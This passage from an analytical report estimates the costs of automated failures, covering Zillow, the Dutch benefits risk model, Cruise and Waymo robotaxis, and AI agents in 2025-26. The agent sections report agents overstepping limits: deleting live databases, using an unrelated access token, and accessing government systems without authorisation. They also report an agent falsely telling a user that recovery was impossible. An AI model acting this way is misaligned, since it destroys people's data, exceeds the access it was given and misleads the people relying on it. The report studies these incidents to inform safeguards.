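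Zillow would have taken some of the write-down even with human valuers, since few people predicted the 2021 housing market well. In November, Zillow's own managers expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, more than the company actually lost on its stock of homes. Zillow's losses are best compared with those of a firm that relied on human valuers and bought at the pace they could manage. Such a firm might have made similar errors on far fewer homes.

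### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax authority also pays benefits, including one that covers part of a family's childcare bill. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the authority's risk classification model scored applications for this benefit by their risk of inaccuracy. The scores helped determine which applications officials examined.

One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Dutch News (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found higher risk scores for applicants without Dutch nationality. A separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022) fed into the same system. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a person's score for childcare benefits. The same report cites an audit that found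 the authorities had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance".

The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used data on dual nationality unnecessarily in three ways: to assess applications, to fight organised fraud and to classify risk automatically (Enforcement Tracker). The tax authority should have deleted the data in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held the records of more than 1.4 million people (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, and its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case an example of how "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

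Removing nationality would have left another problem. A model that predicts inaccuracy will pick out people who misread a form as well as people who cheat, so even a correct prediction can expose an honest family to a fraud investigation.

### The officials and the recovery rule

The consequences for parents depended on people and on the law. Until October 2019, the tax authority applied the benefit rules as all or nothing, with the support of the highest administrative court. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit.

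Suppose a family has a childcare bill of €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents owe the other €2,000 but have receipts for only €1,800. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the authority would ask for the full €10,000 back, instead of the roughly €170 it would reclaim if it reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs they could prove.

Officials were often harsh well before that stage. A letter of 3 July 2026, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), sets out five criteria that the finance ministry uses to decide whether officials treated a parent with bias:

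1. stopping the benefit without an individual assessment;
2. demanding too wide a range of documents;
3. conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation;
4. failing to ask for more information when something was missing;
5. refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Any of these can start with or without a risk score. The parliamentary report on the scandal found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry also found that algorithms had played a key part.

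### The number of victims and the cost of compensation

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to answers the finance ministry gave to parliament in March 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). By then the recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, and the ministry expected the total not to exceed €11.6 billion. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* describes the budget as heading towards €12 billion.

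Those sums are much larger than the basic payments to parents. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what the government had spent. The operation also deals with families' debts, pays for further damage, supports children and former partners, and employs a large staff. If the total reaches €11.6 billion, that will be about €265,000 per recognised parent.

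The repayments the tax authority demanded were transfers from families to the state, and compensation is a transfer back from taxpayers, so neither sum measures the economic loss. That loss includes work parents gave up, homes and businesses they lost, illness, and years spent on appeals. When members of parliament asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage, the ministry gave the range of payments but no estimate of the damage. About 60 per cent of recognised victims received exactly the €30,000 minimum after their assessment, which suggests that the amount is often a poor measure of what a particular family lost.

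The number of victims is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for the recovery operation, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that postal records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied, and she refused to reassess everyone.

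The recovery operation's quick first test also failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts set the recovery body 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them.

The bill may still change. Palmen warned in September that the operation could miss its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), a foundation that handles claims for further damage was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, a ruling that van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). If other children can rely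 on the ruling, costs could rise considerably.

### How much of the cost belongs to the model?

There may be no single percentage of the €11.6 billion that the algorithm caused, even in principle, because its effects and those of the recovery rule multiplied each other. The algorithm influenced which families officials examined, and the rule influenced how much each of those families lost.

Suppose that checks guided by the model reach 3,000 honest families, while random checks would have reached 2,000. Each family loses €20,000 under the all-or-nothing rule and €500 under a proportional one. The total losses, again invented, would be:

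| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checks guided by the model | €60 million | €1.5 million |
| Random checks | €40 million | €1 million |

Removing the model would have saved €20 million of the €60 million lost, and removing the rule would have saved €58.5 million. These savings add up to more than the total loss, so they can't be treated as shares of the blame. An estimate of what AI costs should use the €20 million figure, because it compares the actual outcome with what would have happened under the same law without the model. A government deciding what to fix first should start with the rule, because removing it saves more.

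Nobody has published the real figure corresponding to the €20 million. Calculating it would require knowing how many recognised parents the model had picked out, and how many of those parents officials would have pursued anyway. The available evidence suggests that the model accounts for much less than the whole bill. Officials also used nationality in fraud investigations outside the model, the ministry's five criteria concern officials' conduct, and part of the bill comes from the slow and costly recovery operation. Palmen's letter also says that a parent's victim status often has more than one cause.

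The model had more effect on who suffered. Even without increasing the number of investigations, it would have shifted them towards people without Dutch nationality. That is a serious harm that a total in euros cannot measure.

### Who paid, and what would have caught the errors

Zillow's shareholders and the workers it laid off bore most of its loss, while many homeowners who sold to it did well. The Dutch families bore an external cost, since they had not chosen the model and could not see their scores. Taxpayers, who had no part in the decisions, are now paying to compensate them.

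This difference helps to explain how long each error lasted. Zillow recorded a loss whenever it resold a home for less than it had cost, and it closed the business within months of its largest purchases. The tax authority's accounts showed wrongly reclaimed benefits as money recovered. The authority should have deleted the unlawful data in 2014, but the regulator did not publish its findings until July 2020.

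A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half of its parents had lost the benefit, almost all of them people with foreign backgrounds. The centre and a childminding agency in Eindhoven took their concerns to the regulator, while the tax authority denied using nationality in this way (Dutch News, 2019). The authority could have found the same pattern much earlier by comparing the outcomes of its checks across nationalities. It could also have checked a random sample of applications alongside those with high scores, to learn whether checking high-scoring applications found more fraud than checking at random. A proportional recovery rule would have kept the cost of each mistake low, though it would not have helped detect any.

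Zillow needed a different check: it could have compared its forecasts with resale prices on the homes it had bought, and capped new purchases until enough of those homes had sold. Like Knight Capital, it lacked an effective limit on quantity. With a cap, Zillow would have missed some profitable purchases if the market had kept rising, which is presumably why a company trying to grow quickly would resist one.

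The Dutch data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has since recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards exist, according to NL Times. A halt would stop the profiling from repeating any errors, but officials would still have to choose whom to check. Those choices need testing too, because officials also used nationality in fraud investigations that did not involve the model.

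## Robotaxis: Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are easier to compare with people than the Dutch risk model was, because road crashes produce police reports and insurance claims. In 2023 two American companies, Cruise and Waymo, together had hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise. California suspended Cruise's permits after one accident that October, and GM gave up on the business fourteen months later. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, although California barred it from freeways in November 2026.

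Cruise and Waymo used similar technology, so the contrast between them gives a rough test of whether safety practice made the difference. The test is very rough because it rests on two firms and one severe accident.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs the accident from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a green light. A woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles per hour while she crossed in front of it. Oncoming traffic then made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour, and its driver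 fled.

The impact threw her towards the Cruise car. The software had been tracking both her and the Nissan, but it could not represent a collision between them, and it lost track of her. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The command to brake hard came about half a second after she entered, too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 miles per hour, and the car struck her at 18.6 miles per hour. It then braked to a halt with her underneath.

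The software misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact, so the car set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet before excessive wheel slip made it shut down. Cruise also reported that the car's map failed to show that it was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff in Arizona received a video of the collision, but the dragging was well under way before they could have intervened. As *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out, the manoeuvre was meant as a safety measure, like the piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor.

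Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Koopman disagrees. Braking when she entered the lane would have narrowly avoided the collision, and slowing for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, as California law requires, would have given the car more time. The half-second delay is easier to defend than the acceleration, because a car that brakes whenever its sensors briefly detect something is dangerous too. The dragging is harder still to excuse. Cruise could have made its cars wait for a person's approval before moving after any crash that might involve a pedestrian. A side camera showed part of the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise them. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", though people do get knocked into neighbouring lanes.

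### The incomplete disclosure

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging by the next morning, before Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the national vehicle safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a full video and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

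Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, and noted that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But the lawyers interviewed 88 people from Cruise and none of the regulators' officials. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) adds that GM was also the law firm's client and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The report's criticism of Cruise is more convincing than its finding on intent, because the firm's clients had good reason to dislike the criticism.

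### The cost of the injury and the cost to the business

The woman survived with severe injuries. Koopman cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million. The settlement is a transfer, but it is also the only published indication of the harm's monetary value. It may overstate the harm, because a company in Cruise's position would pay extra to avoid a trial.

The penalties were smaller, totaling about a fifth of the settlement. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for its incomplete crash reports, Cruise paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors over a false report, and California's utilities commission collected $112,500. Cruise also recalled its 950 cars in November 2023. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the repair for a robotaxi is usually a software update, which costs far less than replacing parts.

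The damage to the business was far greater. Cruise stopped driving nationwide. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the company cancelled its expansion plans, dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, and its chief executive resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that the crisis had undercut the strategy of GM's chief executive, Mary Barra. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

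GM had spent most of that $10 billion before October 2023, and it kept some of the technology for driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, so the total doesn't measure what the accident cost. The cost to GM is the difference between what Cruise would have been worth without the accident and what it was worth afterwards, and nobody knows the first number. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident, so GM might have withdrawn anyway.

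The business loss from Cruise's accident was almost certainly larger than the settlement. Suppose Cruise would have been worth $5 billion if it survived and nothing if it closed. If the accident raised the chance of closure from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected loss was $2 billion, or 200 times a $10 million settlement. If it raised the chance by only one percentage point, the expected loss was still $50 million. Society lost less than GM did, because Waymo could serve some of Cruise's riders and the engineers could find other work.

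Losing public permission to operate is therefore a cost of an accident, and often the largest one for the firm. Its size depends more on the value of the business than on the harm to the victim. This gives a company a strong reason to prevent severe accidents, but also a reason to play them down afterwards. Koopman recounts that Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when regulators did not notice the dragging.

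### Waymo's crash record

The most recent figures are Waymo's own. They cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
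| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes. Its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

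Waymo is studying its own product, so its methods deserve scrutiny. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. The other two rows have no such adjustment. Waymo also cannot match the human rates to its own by time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

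Miles without passengers matter more for the cost per journey. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Private cars make few empty trips. If Waymo's share of empty miles were the same everywhere, and each passenger mile replaced a mile in a private car, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 66 per cent. It would be larger if the comparison were with human taxi drivers, who also drive without passengers.

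The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept those they judged a person would typically have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this was 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same places, and there were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

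The injury result almost matches Waymo's, despite the different method and smaller sample. The San Francisco results differ more. IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. IIHS included crashes that damaged only property, and its data stop in 2024. Waymo's extra weighting for dense districts may also explain some of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but based on very few crashes.

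Insurance claims come closer to measuring cost. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than would be expected from human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. An earlier study of only 3.8 million miles found 76 per cent fewer property claims and no injury claims. These studies measure how often people claim, not how much they receive, and a single settlement like Cruise's could exceed the combined cost of hundreds of minor property claims.

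Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate differs from that of human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so the average rate implies about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, and chance could easily hide a halving or doubling of the rate. Waymo therefore does not publish a separate comparison for fatalities. The 95 per cent reduction in its most severe crash category also rests on few events, about three crashes compared with a benchmark of 58, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

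### Recalls and stalled cars

Crash rates don't count failures that involve no collision. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

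Human drivers may also hesitate at a dark junction, but the robotaxis all had to wait for the same office to reply, which made this a common-cause failure. Most of the cost fell on people who had not hired a robotaxi, and nobody has published an estimate of the time they lost. The city had worried about stalled cars for years. Before Cruise's accident, emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Driverless cars must now leave, and stay out of, areas closed off for an emergency, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

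Waymo has issued recalls for other faults. In 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains, and later about 3,000 because some had driven past stopped school buses. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers a 2026 recall for cars that passed signs closing a freeway ramp. By November Waymo was recalling cars for the same kind of fault again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall and another, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand, covered all 4,488 vehicles.

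*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites NHTSA's record of at least eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates a three-car entry on US Route 101 to 5 November. If the two accounts describe the same event, one of the dates is wrong, and only the later date would mean that the update had failed.

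The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway trips, including Phoenix and Miami. This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo has published no figure for the lost revenue. Its crash statistics exclude freeways, so they offer little guidance on the risk.

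### Did better safety assurance make the difference?

Luck, rather than better testing and monitoring, could account for much of why Waymo survived and Cruise did not. Cruise counted the October accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the human benchmark rate, Waymo would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over its 271.3 million miles, and it had 7. Scaled down to five million miles, that is about 1.7 crashes for human drivers and 0.13 for Waymo. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have had roughly a 12 per cent chance of at least one such crash over that distance. One accident cannot establish that Cruise's cars injured pedestrians more often than Waymo's, or even more often than human drivers do.

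A comparison of all crashes would be more informative, but it isn't possible because federal rules do not require companies to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo cars, including some with a human supervising.

Both firms drove in San Francisco in 2023, so location alone does not explain what happened there. But they started their driverless services in different cities. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020 in Phoenix, where human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, the lowest rate among Waymo's five cities. Cruise began in San Francisco, which has the highest rate, at 6.71. Starting on easier roads is arguably a safety practice.

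Cruise was also rushing to expand. On 17 August 2023 one of its cars failed to yield to a fire truck with its siren on and collided with it. The DMV then limited the number of cars Cruise could run, but Cruise kept planning launches in Los Angeles and elsewhere. Waymo has since expanded much further. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Rapid growth on familiar kinds of road does not seem to have made Waymo's cars less safe, but on freeways, a newer environment, the same fault came back after a recall.

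There is little direct evidence about safety assurance. Waymo says it checks every software release against set criteria and writes a formal argument, called a safety case, for why the system is safe enough. Those checks did not keep its cars out of construction zones. Quinn Emanuel said explicitly that it did not assess Cruise's safety processes, but Koopman's account reveals weaknesses in them, especially Cruise's decisions to let a car move by itself after hitting what might be a person and to keep its fleet running after the accident.

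The case is stronger for incident investigation and reporting, which are also part of safety assurance. Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging without better sensors, and bad luck does not explain three weeks of incomplete disclosure. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The DMV might have suspended Cruise anyway because of the injury, and its action against Waymo shows that it will restrict a company even when nobody is hurt.

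Waymo lost access to freeways but kept operating on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is best. Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes new California rules that authorise such targeted restrictions, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. These restrictions keep the cost of losing permission to operate closer to the size of the problem, which gives a company less reason to hide the problem.

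## AI agents that damaged live computer systems, 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi company needs a permit before its cars may drive without a human, but a software developer can give an AI agent control of a company's servers without one. An agent with that access can delete a firm's records in seconds. Between July 2025 and July 2026 several people described how this had happened to them, some in great detail. Most got their data back, and nobody has published a full cost for any of the deletions. In autumn 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a different kind of accident, in which their agents had acted on outside organisations' systems. These accidents seem to have caused little damage, but in October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to find out what its agents had done.

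### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, which hosts other firms' software. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task for PocketOS. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live, or "production", system.

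The agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It needed an access token to do this, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it also gave full control of the company's Railway account, including the power to delete things.

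The agent then sent Railway a single command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy, which got the software working again, but three months of bookings were missing. He spent the day helping his clients rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

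Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's engineer Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but conceded that its design had not made the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly had no such protection. His reply only partly answers Crane's complaint about tokens. The levels he describes for a firm's own tokens limit which projects a token can reach, but he does not mention a limit on what it can do there, so a narrower token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion.

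Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its written answer. The answer lists the rules the agent had broken and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, much as it generates any other reply. Crane's more useful point is that written instructions to a model are only advice. PocketOS and Cursor had both told the agent not to run destructive commands, but Railway's system would carry out any command that came with a valid token.

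### The recovery of PocketOS's data

Early reports that PocketOS had lost its data for good were wrong. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware, whose first story was bleaker, describes the recovery as apparently complete in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

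The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but omits the later recovery, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page does mention. The 30-hour figure also needs correcting, because it comes from a post that Crane wrote while he was still waiting for the data. He announced the recovery on Sunday, so PocketOS went without its latest records for longer, perhaps about two days, although its software was running on old data for part of that time.

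The restoration took half an hour and could in principle have happened on Friday evening, so most of the cost came from the delay. The delay arose partly because the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's own interface. It is unclear when Cooper first knew about the deletion. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out, but Crane's original post says he messaged Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply.

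Nobody has estimated the accident's total cost. If 100 rental firms each spent 20 hours on emergency work at $30 an hour, their labor would cost $60,000, not counting Crane's time, Railway's time or the wait at the counters. This figure could be far too high or too low, depending on how many clients PocketOS actually had. Nearly all of the cost would be external, since the rental firms chose PocketOS's software but had no say in its use of an agent. Permanent loss of the data would have cost much more, so an estimate based on the first reports would be far too high.

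### Other deletions, and a runaway bill

Four other cases, set beside PocketOS, show how little anyone has published about cost.

| Case | Known cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's database on Replit, July 2025 | A promised refund; no total | Data recovered |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 24 hours offline; about 10 per cent added to the cloud bill | Database fully restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A weekend of emergency work; no total | Data restored, apparently in full |
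| GPT-5.6 deletions, July 2026 | No figure | One of three developers recovered from backups; no recovery reported for the others |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | None reported |

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using Replit to build an app. Replit's AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could reach the live records because Replit then used the same database for development and live use.

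It also told Lemkin, falsely, that recovery was impossible. He restored the data himself, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. An owner who believed it might have abandoned records that still existed, so the false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also announced that it would separate live databases from development ones and add a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

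The DataTalks.Club deletion happened while a person was watching. Alexey Grigorev, who described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* under the name alexeyondata, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a list called the state file. He had changed computers and left the list on the old one, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates.

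Grigorev noticed the duplicates, stopped the work and told the agent to remove only them. Meanwhile, he copied the old list across. The agent loaded it and then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev did not realise that the list now described his real systems, so the proposal seemed logical to him and he let the command run. It wiped the servers, the network and a database holding two and a half years of students' coursework, along with the backups he could see. Fortune (2026) also traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

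AWS staff found a copy that did not appear on Grigorev's screen and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He had paid for faster AWS support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. He had put the two projects on shared equipment, against the agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month. If his cloud bill is above $100 a month, the extra support costs more than he saved by sharing.

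Grigorev calls the accident his own fault. A program now checks each night that his latest backup works. He also reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which takes up some of the time the agent used to save him. A firm that responded to every accident this way could lose more from slower work than from further deletions, so the cheapest safeguards are those that let the agent keep working but make its mistakes reversible. Railway added such a safeguard when it extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

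In July 2026, similar accidents happened to unconnected users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three. Joey Kudish's agent finished its task and then began a clean-up he had not requested, deleting files from his home folder. Bruno Lemos reported that the model ran destructive tests on a live database and emptied its tables. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access to it.

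OpenAI investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on its coding agent Codex, called "a handful of reports" of deleted home folders. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Sottiaux says the deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access and switched off the protections that confine it. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake. Because the deletions shared a cause, they were a small common-cause failure.

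OpenAI had some warning, according to Ticong, because its own document on the model's risks described a case in which a user approved deleting three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent could not find them, so it deleted three others, and unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI recommended supervision during long jobs and, after the July complaints, promised extra safeguards.

An agent can also lose money without destroying anything. A report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000. The longer such a loop runs, the more it costs. At an invented rate of $500 an hour, it would take 100 hours to reach $50,000, and a $1,000 spending limit would stop it after two. If the money pays for computing, society loses the electricity and machine time the loop used, but the supplier's profit is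 a transfer, not a loss to society.

### Agents on other organisations' systems

During tests and internal use at AI companies in 2026, agents repeatedly read data they should not have seen. Such access does not interrupt service, so the owner may not learn of it for months, whereas somebody usually notices within minutes when an agent deletes a live database and the service stops.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report with the same count. These events count as accidents because no person intended them.

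In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government website for health statistics on 18 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public on 23 September. Hashim writes in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (2026) that the agent reached data that was not yet public but does not seem to have been particularly sensitive. Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that it did not access anyone's medical records, and that officials heard about the breaches almost three months after they occurred. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner.

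On the day of the apology, OpenAI found another case, from June, in which its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and unpublished historical bushfire data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, counts this as the sixth Australian government site to be notified. OpenAI told the state after a 48-hour review, so nearly all the delay came before the discovery. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) describes this as one of a "flurry" of similar disclosures. OpenAI also said its agents had accessed some data from U.S. government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

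Some of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI's agents also got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff looked at the alert and misjudged it, whereas Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 e-mails in 2012. More alerts would not have corrected the decision at OpenAI, but a rule to stop the test after any unauthorised access might have.

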